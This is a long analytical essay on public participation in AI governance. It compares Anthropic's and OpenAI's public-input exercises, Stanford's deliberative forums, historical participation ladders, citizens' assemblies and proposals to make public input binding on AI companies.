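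The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which statements to remove. Most of its criteria are hard to object to, but some decisions limited what the exercise could cover. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. That was reasonable in 2023, but it would need revisiting for an AI agent that can send email. It also removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI, because the organisers wanted principles for how a model should behave. Participants therefore could not use the exercise to say who should have access to one.

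### How the selection rule avoided the hard questions

Staff chose among the remaining statements using Polis's score for agreement across groups, which multiplies the groups' estimated approval rates. Polis had sorted participants into two groups, of 708 and 386 people in the raw data. Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to get in, which a statement could reach with roughly 85 per cent approval in both groups, or 95 per cent in one and 76 per cent in the other.

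Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so staff went down the ranking of the public's ideas until they also had 95. They matched the number to keep the training comparable, and because they didn't know how the method would handle a longer document. The 0.72 cutoff resulted from this count, not from a judgment about how much agreement was sufficient.

A rule like this protects each group from the other, but it also excludes statements that divide them. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists two rejected statements, one giving the common good priority over individual rights and the other putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Americans disagree about which should come first, and the public constitution doesn't settle the question. A model still has to respond when a user raises it, so its answer depends on the developer's decision or on whatever the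 model absorbed in training.

The included principles can also conflict. One is to prefer the most courteous response, while another is to prefer a response that goes along with a conversation "without filter". Huang and colleagues admit that they did not address such trade-offs and left them to the model.

Staff also removed duplicates, so that an idea would not count for more just because several people had typed it. As a result, "Choose the response that is least scary" and the principle about not threatening humanity each count as one principle out of 75, and nobody asked participants which mattered more. Anthropic's own text is repetitive, using the word "harmless" six times. The company says it is not sure that removing duplicates was right, since keeping them would in some ways have reflected majority opinion better.

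Rewording a statement for training could also change its meaning. Participants had said that AI should never control, rule or lead humans. Because the training method compares responses, this prohibition became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". The grader has to prefer one response even if both violate the original prohibition.

### What the two models did differently

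By the organisers' count, about half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Four of Anthropic's 58 principles are about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. None of the public's 75 mentions those cultures, although one of the opening statements was a call for respect for non-Western perspectives. The panel was American, so it may not be the best judge of that omission.

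Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public model and 72.4 for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The difference was especially large for disability and physical appearance.

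Human raters also compared the models. Huang and colleagues report no significant difference in helpfulness, but the standard model scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, a gap that was only just statistically significant. On the scale they used, which comes from chess ratings, 22 points means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53 per cent of the time. According to Anthropic's post, the raters found no significant differences. The gap is too small to matter much, but the post omits the one result that went against the public's version.

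The models' answers sometimes differed in ways that fit their constitutions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. But the public model refused political survey questions more often than the standard model did. Both behaviors could come from the public constitution's emphasis on objectivity, since a model can defend a scientific fact and still refuse to take sides on abortion.

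None of this measures whether the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues did not test this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) still described it as uninvestigated. Anthropic also admits that it was probably a mistake to use the same training prompts for both models. If few of those prompts involved disabled users, for example, the principle about disability had little chance to change the model.

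The bias result is the best evidence that consultation improved the model, but it comes from a single comparison on one type of test, and Anthropic calls the difference small. Staff could presumably have got the same improvement by writing the public's principle about disability themselves, but they hadn't. People who argue for consulting widely would predict this kind of contribution from the public.

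The instructions had told participants that the company would use their rules to "directly instruct" its chatbot, but it used them to train a research model. The exercise had one traceable effect on the product, amounting to one principle out of 75. In March 2024, Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 reported that the company had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research.

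### OpenAI pays for prototypes

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to build ways of collecting public input on AI. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, from OpenAI, describes the launch that year of OpenAI's discussion forum, where Siddarth and Huang presented their ideas. One of the ten teams developed generative social choice, which produces several statements instead of one.

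The grants produced useful research, but OpenAI had said from the start that the experiments would not bind it. Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

OpenAI then started asking people itself. Its models follow the Model Spec, a public document that describes how they should behave. In February 2025, the company reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications", but said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

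### Ranking answers in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort involving about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

OpenAI showed each person between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. Participants, who weren't asked to read the Model Spec, ranked the answers and gave their reasons. A language model read the Model Spec and ranked the same answers according to its rules. Differences between the rankings might reveal a rule the public disliked.

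This design has an advantage over voting on principles. Nearly everyone approves of "be respectful", but they may disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful. Huang and colleagues had recommended showing participants examples of behaviour for this reason.

On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

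The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Two people ranking four answers at random would agree, on average, on three of the six possible pairs. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, guessing would therefore score 50 per cent, and 80 per cent is well short of a consensus. But OpenAI deliberately picked prompts on which people might disagree, so agreement on ordinary requests would probably be higher.

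A more serious problem with the comparison is that OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, as the company acknowledges. The model's rankings may therefore have matched people's because of that training, regardless of what was in the Model Spec. One way to check would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec. If its rankings still matched people's 80 per cent of the time, we could learn almost nothing about the document from that figure.

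### From rankings to rules

OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording, and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The second method would not work with a million people, because no researcher could read all their responses, but the researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for instance, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

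The proposals then went to internal review, where staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, gives examples:

- *Adopted:* clearer wording on political persuasion. The old text allowed "general" persuasive content. The new text allows content written for a broad audience, whatever the topic and whichever politician or party it concerns, provided it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups.
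- *Not adopted:* political content tailored to particular people or groups, which many participants wanted. OpenAI cited the risk of large-scale targeting of individuals.
- *Not adopted at that stage:* erotica for consenting adults, which a large share supported. OpenAI said this fitted its existing intentions but needed more work to do safely.

The refusal on political targeting may well have been right. Someone ranking four answers to one request sees a user getting help with a letter, not a campaign sending ten million letters, each tailored to its reader's fears. OpenAI concedes that participants judged behaviour without weighing such trade-offs. It gives the similar example of erotica, which participants ranked without considering children's safety or emotional dependence.

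But if participants lacked information, OpenAI could have given it to them and asked again, as Demos planned to do in Camden. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so we don't know whether they would have accepted its objection. A company could reject any public proposal by saying the public had overlooked something.

Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adult users after all. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the decision against public criticism. OpenAI had already been leaning that way, so the decision can't simply be credited to the participants. The criticism also suggests that people who rank answers privately may want quite different things from people who comment on a company's announcement, or at least have different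 things in mind.

OpenAI lists other limitations, including the small sample, the English requirement and its own choice of prompts. It also raises a "legitimacy" concern, because people may find it hard to follow how automated steps turned their rankings into rules. It acknowledges that the public is less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy, which neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override.

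OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company now writes the document. Any employee can propose and debate changes, dozens have contributed text, and a group from several departments gives final approval. People outside the company can only suggest changes. OpenAI credits public feedback with many revisions, but treats it as one influence alongside internal testing, new products and its own safety policies.

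### Meta, Stanford and the companies that build agents

Meta let people talk to one another more than OpenAI or Anthropic did. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, on what it called a Community Forum. According to Landemore, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 and 2024, Meta held two more forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed questions such as whether chatbots should be open about what they are and how long companies should keep users' data.

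Landemore takes these forums as proof that deliberation can work on a large scale. They show that a company can organise it, but she doesn't name any product decision that resulted from them, and she describes the forums on AI as "one-off pilots measuring sentiment".

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the same approach with several companies at once. This Industry-Wide Forum was a deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight. The lab's *People Shaping AI* names Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Outside organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance, and some supplied experts.

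Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial matters. During the discussions they became open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess.

This is more useful to a designer than a ranking of answers because it includes the condition people put on their consent. Someone who says "no agents near my bank account" and someone who says "only if I confirm each payment" might give the same answer in an ordinary survey. But the announcement gives no percentages from before or after the discussion, so readers can't tell how many people changed their minds. If half the participants came from each country, the margin of error for each country would be about six percentage points.

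The companies gave friendly responses, but none named anything it would build, change or abandon. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results showed the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's priorities. The lab planned another forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions.

### Claude's new constitution and 81,000 interviews

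In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore says the company wrote it the same way as the old one, with a small internal team that consulted the model itself and a handful of outside experts. In its announcement, Anthropic described the process similarly and said it expected to keep seeking expert advice and revising the text. Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in the process.

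She finds this especially odd because Anthropic had recently shown that it could reach them. In one week in 2025, it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. The topics included how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

Landemore doesn't suggest that these interviews shaped the constitution, and they were a poor substitute for consulting people about it. A woman who tells an interviewer that she hopes AI will help her run her bakery hasn't said whether Claude should help a rival bakery write misleading advertisements, or obey its developer when the developer is wrong. Anthropic's staff may have learned a good deal about people's lives from the interviews, but that is different from letting people help choose the rules.

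The interviews also reached only people who already used Claude. Under the all-affected principle, someone who loses her job to an AI system has at least as strong a claim to be heard as someone who uses one to plan a holiday.

Even if a small team drafts an AI constitution, the public could help choose its aims beforehand or vote on the draft afterwards. National constitutions usually have drafters too. A company could defend using a small team on the grounds that it can produce a coherent text, whereas the public constitution of 2023 reads as if many people wrote it without consulting each other. For example, it asks for the response with "the least jealousy towards humans", the most convenient one and the most acceptable one.

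### Would asking a billion people help?

Landemore wants AI companies to use their products to consult the world. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, by OpenAI's count, and Meta reports a similar number for its assistant. She proposes starting with a quick consultation asking people what they want AI to do and what it should never do. Participants would then hold discussions online, followed by citizens' assemblies. The final assembly would be global and could replace anything the earlier stages had produced.

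She admits that the quick version would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. She also cites an investigation by The Economist into 25 leading models, the kind that would summarise what humanity said. It found that their values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries surveyed.

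The number of participants is less of an advantage than it seems because, as in GM Nation?, people would choose whether to take part. The later parts of the plan, where people can hear objections and change the draft, are more valuable, and a company can't provide them just by adding a question to its app.

### Comparing the exercises

| | Who framed the question | Who took part | Did they weigh trade-offs? | What changed |
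|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, though participants could add statements | 1,002 US adults familiar with AI | No, they voted on each statement separately | A research model, and later one principle for Claude |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI, which chose the prompts and answers | About 1,000 people who read English, in 19 countries | No, they ranked answers one prompt at a time | Some wording in the Model Spec |
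| Industry-Wide Forum | Stanford and its partners, with outside checks on the briefing | 503 people in the US and India | To some extent, by discussing risks and safeguards | No product decision that the organisers have named |
| Anthropic's user interviews | Anthropic | Nearly 81,000 Claude users | Their main subject was uses and hopes | No known change to the constitution |

The exercises with the most deliberation have had the least visible effect. This may be partly because a company can add a sentence to a rulebook much more easily than it can apply the conclusion that people want safeguards. It may also be because Anthropic and OpenAI were changing their own documents, while six companies shared the Industry-Wide Forum and none was responsible for acting on its results.

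In every exercise, participants also answered a narrower question than what AI is for. They could say how a chatbot should talk about politics, but not whether the company should build a more powerful one, how fast, or who should get the profits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and worry that their method could distract from public input into a company's own decisions. The Swiss assembly, which did not answer to a company, proposed a tax on firms whose AI destroys jobs.

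In every case the company could refuse the result without anyone's permission. It accepted only changes it had little reason to resist, such as a principle about disability that its staff had overlooked or a clearer statement of an existing policy on political content. These improvements show that companies can learn from the public. Showing that the public has any power over them would require a case where participants heard the company's objections, still disagreed, and got their way.

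## How can public input gain power over decisions?

The public has power over a decision if its answer takes effect even when the people in charge wanted a different one. Most of the exercises described so far did not give the public this power. After Britain's GM debate and the AI companies' consultations, the organisation that had asked the question was free to choose which answers to act on. For the public to have power, something has to oblige that organisation to act, such as a law, a contract, a large customer or a promise it can't break without serious consequences.

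### Rungs and levels

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on involving residents in Model Cities, a programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) called participation "a categorical term for citizen power" and ranked eight kinds by how much power they give citizens.

On the two lowest rungs, *manipulation* and *therapy*, officials use residents' names to show support for a plan, or treat their complaints as personal failings to be cured. *Informing*, *consultation* and *placation* let residents receive information, give their views or advise from a few seats on a board, but officials still decide. Arnstein called this tokenism. Residents first gain power through *partnership*, where they share decisions with officials under rules that neither side can change alone. With *delegated power*, residents have most of the seats or a veto,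 and with *citizen control* they run the programme.

At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked a mostly hostile crowd for a show of hands on each part of a plan that residents had not helped to write. An observer compared the vote on a health clinic to asking who favours motherhood. Surveys could mislead too. Poor mothers kept saying they most wanted playgrounds, but nobody had told most of them what else was on offer. Arnstein thought they might have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

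Consultation can still improve a plan. Local shops in Denver were overcharging people, and planners assumed that these customers needed lessons in shopping. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application unless they could rewrite it. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and the right to delay plans until the city settled any disagreements with them. Arnstein found that residents shared significant power in about 15 of the first 75 cities in the programme, and that in all but one of them it took angry demands to get it. If technology companies behave like those city halls, they won't give up much power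 just because a consultation went well.

She also took seriously the objections that citizen control can be costly and inefficient, that opportunists can exploit it, and that residents may win control of a programme without enough money to run it.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a newer scale for measuring how much of a decision about AI a company or government has handed over.

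| Level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Decides alone |
| 1 | Asks the public when it likes, about what it likes, and interprets the answer |
| 2 | Lets a public process write the decision, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Accepts the result as binding, if it is feasible |
| 4 | Also commits to start a binding process automatically in certain conditions, such as before it releases a new model |
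| 5 | Also lets the public process settle when and how to use such processes |

OpenAI's collective alignment project was at level 1 on this scale, because the company chose the prompts, interpreted the rankings and decided which proposals to refuse. To reach level 2, the company would have had to say what would count as a good reason for refusing a proposal before it asked anyone for their views.

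Ovadya and colleagues don't think a higher level is always better. A binding process also needs informed and representative participants, protection against manipulation, and an organisation that can actually commit itself to the outcome. If Britain had made its GM debate binding, the 36,557 people who chose to send in forms would have set the policy for everyone else. An organisation can also use different levels for different decisions, or agree to be bound for only two years.

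### When consultation gives cover

Arnstein reproduced a 1968 French student poster that conjugates "to participate" for I, you, he and we, but ends with "they profit". She argued that consulting people without giving them power can be worse than not consulting them, because it lets officials claim they considered every side.

Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples. People do unpaid work when a company trains a model on their data without asking. A one-off focus group is consultation. Justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build a model.

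*Power to the People?* (Birhane et al., 2022) describes a precedent in office technology. In the 1970s and 1980s, large American companies brought users into the design process to make better products more quickly and cheaply. Consumers gained something from this, but participants didn't necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power.

Ovadya and colleagues reply that early efforts such as Anthropic's public constitution, though imperfect, build the knowledge that companies need to go further. They may be right, but Anthropic didn't go further with its new constitution in 2026. Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that many in the field saw the pioneering projects as "nice to have" and that the projects were easy to keep away from the real decisions.

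This can happen without bad faith. A team may sincerely want the public's views but have no authority over the product. Two checks help to identify cover: whether the organisation asked before or after it made the main choice, and whether it can name something it would have done differently without the public's answer. Anthropic can name its principle on disability, a small but real change.

### Do existing democracies already do this?

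The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs more public participation. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that more participation would partly duplicate institutions that already govern AI, including legislatures, regulators and courts. It would also be expensive, and the cost could create injustices. He would rather make the existing institutions more democratic than ask more people to take part in more decisions.

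People can easily underestimate how much time assemblies take. Members of Ireland's assembly on biodiversity spent nearly 1,100 days between them on one subject. If every hospital that wanted to use an AI system to read scans had to hold an assembly, the members would spend most of their time on questions that a medical regulator could answer better. People with more free time would also have more influence.

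His point about duplication holds only where existing institutions have power over the decision. A voter in Kenya can't vote out the American officials who regulate the models she uses. Even a voter's own government may not follow public opinion. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Depending on the wording, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown. The polls show that asking the public what it wants isn't redundant just because a country holds elections, although an elected government is entitled to disagree with a poll and respondents usually haven't weighed the drawbacks.

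I think Himmelreich is right about routine decisions but much less convincing about the few large ones that no institution clearly covers. His preferred remedy could also include assemblies, since a legislature or regulator can build one into its own procedures.

### France's promise "without filter"

President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after months of protests that began over a fuel tax. Organisers used a lottery to choose 150 people who roughly matched the French population. Their task was to find fair ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. The members met for seven weekends, with lawyers to help them draft, and produced 149 proposals.

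Macron accepted 146 of them but rejected a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers and parliament altered many of those he had accepted. The members had wanted to end domestic flights by 2025 wherever a train took less than four hours. The climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, and the resulting ban covered only three routes. The members had also asked for a moratorium on 5G networks until the government had assessed the effects on health and the climate, but the government auctioned the frequencies in autumn 2020 anyway.

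People disagree about how much of the convention's work France enacted, mainly because they disagree about how to count proposals that it enacted only in part, such as the one on flights. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted only about 10 per cent of the proposals as taken up unchanged. Averchenkova and colleagues (2024), at the London School of Economics, found that the government had carried out about 20 per cent in full and about 50 per cent in part or through alternative measures. From the same data, a minister could say that France had acted on roughly 70 per cent of the proposals, and a critic that it had carried out 20 per cent. The convention's members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10.

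Macron's promise sounded like level 3, but a president can't bind parliament. It didn't really reach level 2 either, because he chose his exceptions after reading the proposals instead of setting out his criteria in advance. A more credible promise would have guaranteed a parliamentary vote on the citizens' original text before any vote on the ministers' version. Parliament could still have rejected the original, but only in public.

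There is a case for the filter, since voters had elected the parliament but not the 150. The members also recommended a referendum on only a few of their proposals, so the rest of the country never had the chance to approve the others.

### A review board with a city behind it

A panel of residents had more effect in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which scientists had discussed at Asilomar the year before. *When the Future Came to City Hall* (Observer, 2026) recounts how the city set up a review board whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead with safeguards much like those the scientists had proposed. The city council wrote safeguards into law in early 1977.

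The board had an advantage because the city could regulate any laboratory inside its borders. The city had also asked for a halt to the riskier experiments while the board worked, so the scientists needed an answer. French ministers, by contrast, lost nothing by delaying or weakening a proposal.

Observers credit the clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge. The rules may have helped, but Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were already there. Because the board approved the research, the case doesn't show what the city would have done if the board had rejected it.

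### Advising a body that already decides

Four newer approaches try to connect public input to decisions about technology. For each, we can ask who authorised it, what happens if decision-makers ignore it, whether it can keep up with the technology, and who could manipulate it for their own purposes.

The simplest approach is for the public to advise an institution that already has authority. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments England's health service should provide, and the service normally has to fund the medicines NICE approves. These decisions depend on values as well as evidence. In a programme called NICE Listens, members of the public study a difficult question, hear from experts who disagree, deliberate and make recommendations. Outside contractors run the sessions. NICE has chosen AI as the next subject and will ask how people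 want health and social care to use it, what part it should play in NICE's own work, and which principles NICE should follow.

The approach has a clear mandate and works well when decisions must be made quickly. A dialogue takes time, but a committee can then apply the resulting principles to dozens of products without consulting the public on each one.

Enforcement is weaker. NICE says the dialogue will "help inform" its approach, which is level 1. It could go further by stating in each piece of AI guidance which of the public's recommendations it followed and why it did not follow the others. The framing is also a concern, because the government wants the health service to be the most AI-enabled care system in the world and NICE has already published a plan for adopting AI. The participants may well influence how the service uses AI, but they are joining late to question whether it should.

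### Turning public criteria into tests

With Weval, a system built by the Collective Intelligence Project, people who know a subject can help evaluate AI models without first getting an institution to listen. They write questions for the models and criteria for judging the answers. The Project can then test a model on them, publish the results, and repeat the test when a new version comes out.

In one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped to define political bias, producing 400 prompts and 107 criteria. The Collective Intelligence Project reports more than 70 per cent agreement across the political groups on what counts as bias. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, it also worked with civic groups there to test how well models answered practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic answers of little use, often even when the question supplied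 the local context.

A list of criteria still doesn't show which ones matter most, so whoever chooses the weights can change how models rank. Suppose one model meets 97 of the 107 criteria and another meets 92, but all ten of the first model's failures involve treating one party's supporters unfairly. Those supporters would reasonably prefer the second model, despite its lower total.

Nobody has to act on the results of the Collective Intelligence Project's evaluations. The project says that they influenced how companies tuned and released models in 2025, and that they gave the governments of India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka independent assessments, but it doesn't name a model that a company changed or held back because of them. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft Research among its partners and Google's charity among its funders, so it depends on some of the firms it is trying to influence.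 Once a test is public, a company can also train its model to pass without improving how the model behaves elsewhere.

The federal government could use its purchasing power to enforce the public's choices about AI. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public with 100,000 signatures. To win federal contracts that require this standard, a company would have to offer a model trained on one of the three.

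This is a clever way to give a lay body power without a new regulator. But the council would only choose among texts written by others, and experts from government and industry would prepare its members' training. If every strong candidate text came from an AI company, the public would be choosing among the companies' ideas. The companies could also keep selling different models to everyone else.

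### Changing who sits on the board

Public input would need less outside enforcement if the public had a role in governing the company. When the Collective Intelligence Project started, it proposed a "CI corporation" as part of its plan to escape the trilemma by remaking technology institutions. The ownership and board of this new kind of company would answer to the people its technology affects as well as to investors.

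The CI corporation seems to have dropped out of the Collective Intelligence Project's main work. The organisation's review of 2025 describes surveys, tests and partnerships at length and sets out priorities for 2026, but does not mention the idea. Surveys and tests are much easier to start because nobody has to persuade investors to give up control.

OpenAI's history suggests how hard that would be. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns and put a non-profit board in charge. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. In 2025 the company removed the caps, although the non-profit kept the right to appoint the board. The board had never represented the public, but the episode shows that legal control may not be enough when staff and investors can go elsewhere.

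Law can make board seats harder to take away. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, and the owners can't abolish those seats. But the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, has an extra vote in a tie. Seats for the public would raise the boundary problem again, because a company has a list of its workers but no list of everyone its products affect.

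A company can also give an outside body power over a narrow matter. Rose points to Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts should stay up. Meta accepts those rulings as binding, but not the board's wider policy advice. The board is a precedent for binding a company, but not for public participation, because its members are experts and public figures.

### An assembly for the world

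None of this would settle how fast the whole world should develop AI. In August 2026, Landemore published a plan for a worldwide consultation in three tiers. The first would consult people through the companies' chatbots and produce a draft global AI constitution within months, so there would at least be a draft if time ran out. The draft would show where regions differ, for example if people in Europe put privacy first and people in Africa put development first. In the second tier, people would correct the draft in online discussions with AI facilitators. The third would hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, leading up to a global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations.

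No court could enforce this constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which still gives campaigners a standard to hold them to. She adds that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chips. But some government would have to impose that penalty, and the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips, would be the hardest country to exclude.

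In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang addressed the race to develop frontier AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for slower development, and Altman had agreed. But each company fears that its rivals won't slow down, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

They argue that this is a *stag hunt*, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. In their version, the stag is enough time to make AI safe and the hare is a temporary lead. We can give the outcomes some illustrative values, with yours first and your rival's second:

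| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You race | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If you think your rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to you and racing is worth 3, so slowing down is the better choice if *p* is above 0.75. No one has to force you to slow down, but you need good evidence about your rival. This gets harder with more rivals. If five rivals are each 90 per cent likely to slow down, independently of one another, the chance that all of them do is only 59 per cent.

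Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need verification and a witness they all trust. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own definitions of risk can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the world's people and is independent of companies and governments.

The argument depends on winning the race alone being worth 3, as in the bottom left of the table. If it were worth 5, you would do better by racing whatever your rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance wouldn't help. Some leaders seem to see it that way. Hendrix quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), China's foreign ministry responded to the calls to slow down by warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition".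 An assembly might change leaders' minds about what winning is worth, but that is different from reassuring them about their rivals.

Ordinary citizens also can't detect a secret training run. They would depend on inspectors whom both governments agreed to admit, and those inspectors might provide most of the reassurance without an assembly. The assembly could still help set the limits that inspectors check. Its independence would be hard to protect, because a member from an authoritarian country might not feel free to criticise her government.

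Progress towards a global citizens' assembly on AI has been slow. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for choosing citizens by lottery. In 2024 Landemore hoped that a permanent global assembly would begin at a UN summit that September. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that one was being set up but would start with climate change.

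Citizens' assemblies don't have to keep pace with the technology if they work before and after urgent decisions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that they set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether officials stayed within those limits.

Davies and his colleagues are campaigning for a "citizens' track", which has a more modest aim. They want meetings like the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the first of which was scheduled for July 2026, to have "docking points", where officials would hear and consider the results of assemblies held around the world. At the end of that month, the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and by September, according to Davies and the other organisers, it was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies. A docking point would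 let people be heard but not vote, so it would be level 1 at best. The UN could also grant one without asking any government to give up power.

| Route | Who authorises it? | What if decision-makers ignore it? | Can it keep up? | Who could bend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE Listens | A public body | Nothing automatic | Yes, if it sets principles for many cases | NICE, through the question |
| Weval | Nobody, and it needs no permission to test a public model | Bad publicity, or lost sales if customers care | Yes, once the tests exist | Funders, and companies that train for the test |
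| CI corporation | Founders and investors | The company's own rules, while they last | Yes, the board meets anyway | Investors and staff |
| Global assembly | Nobody yet, perhaps the UN | Loss of reputation | A draft in months, assemblies in years | Companies that run the consultation, and governments |

### Will the losers accept the result?

If the public gains power over a decision, some people won't get the result they wanted. Political scientists call their willingness to accept it anyway *losers' consent*. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could increase this willingness.

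Researchers recruited 181 people in the United States and asked them to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a visualisation that placed the interviewees along a line from opposition to support. Viewers could click on an interviewee to read about them and hear recordings of them describing their experiences. This let the researchers compare people who had only the interview, only the visualisation, both or neither. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

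Among people who were not interviewed, those who saw the visualisation trusted the outcome more than those who saw nothing, by 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw it trusted the outcome more than about 76 per cent of those who saw nothing. They also understood the decision better and saw the other participants as more rational. The effect on willingness to comply was about half as large as the effect on trust, and less certain. Their support for the policies hardly changed, so they seem to have accepted losing without changing their minds.

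The interview made people feel more heard but didn't increase their trust. Among interviewees, the visualisation raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people who had put more into the process may have been more disappointed when they lost. If so, this could be a problem for citizens' assemblies, which take much more than 45 minutes.

The study was small, and no real wage depended on the result. It also used a weak comparison group, whose members saw neither the other participants nor any detailed reasons for the decision.

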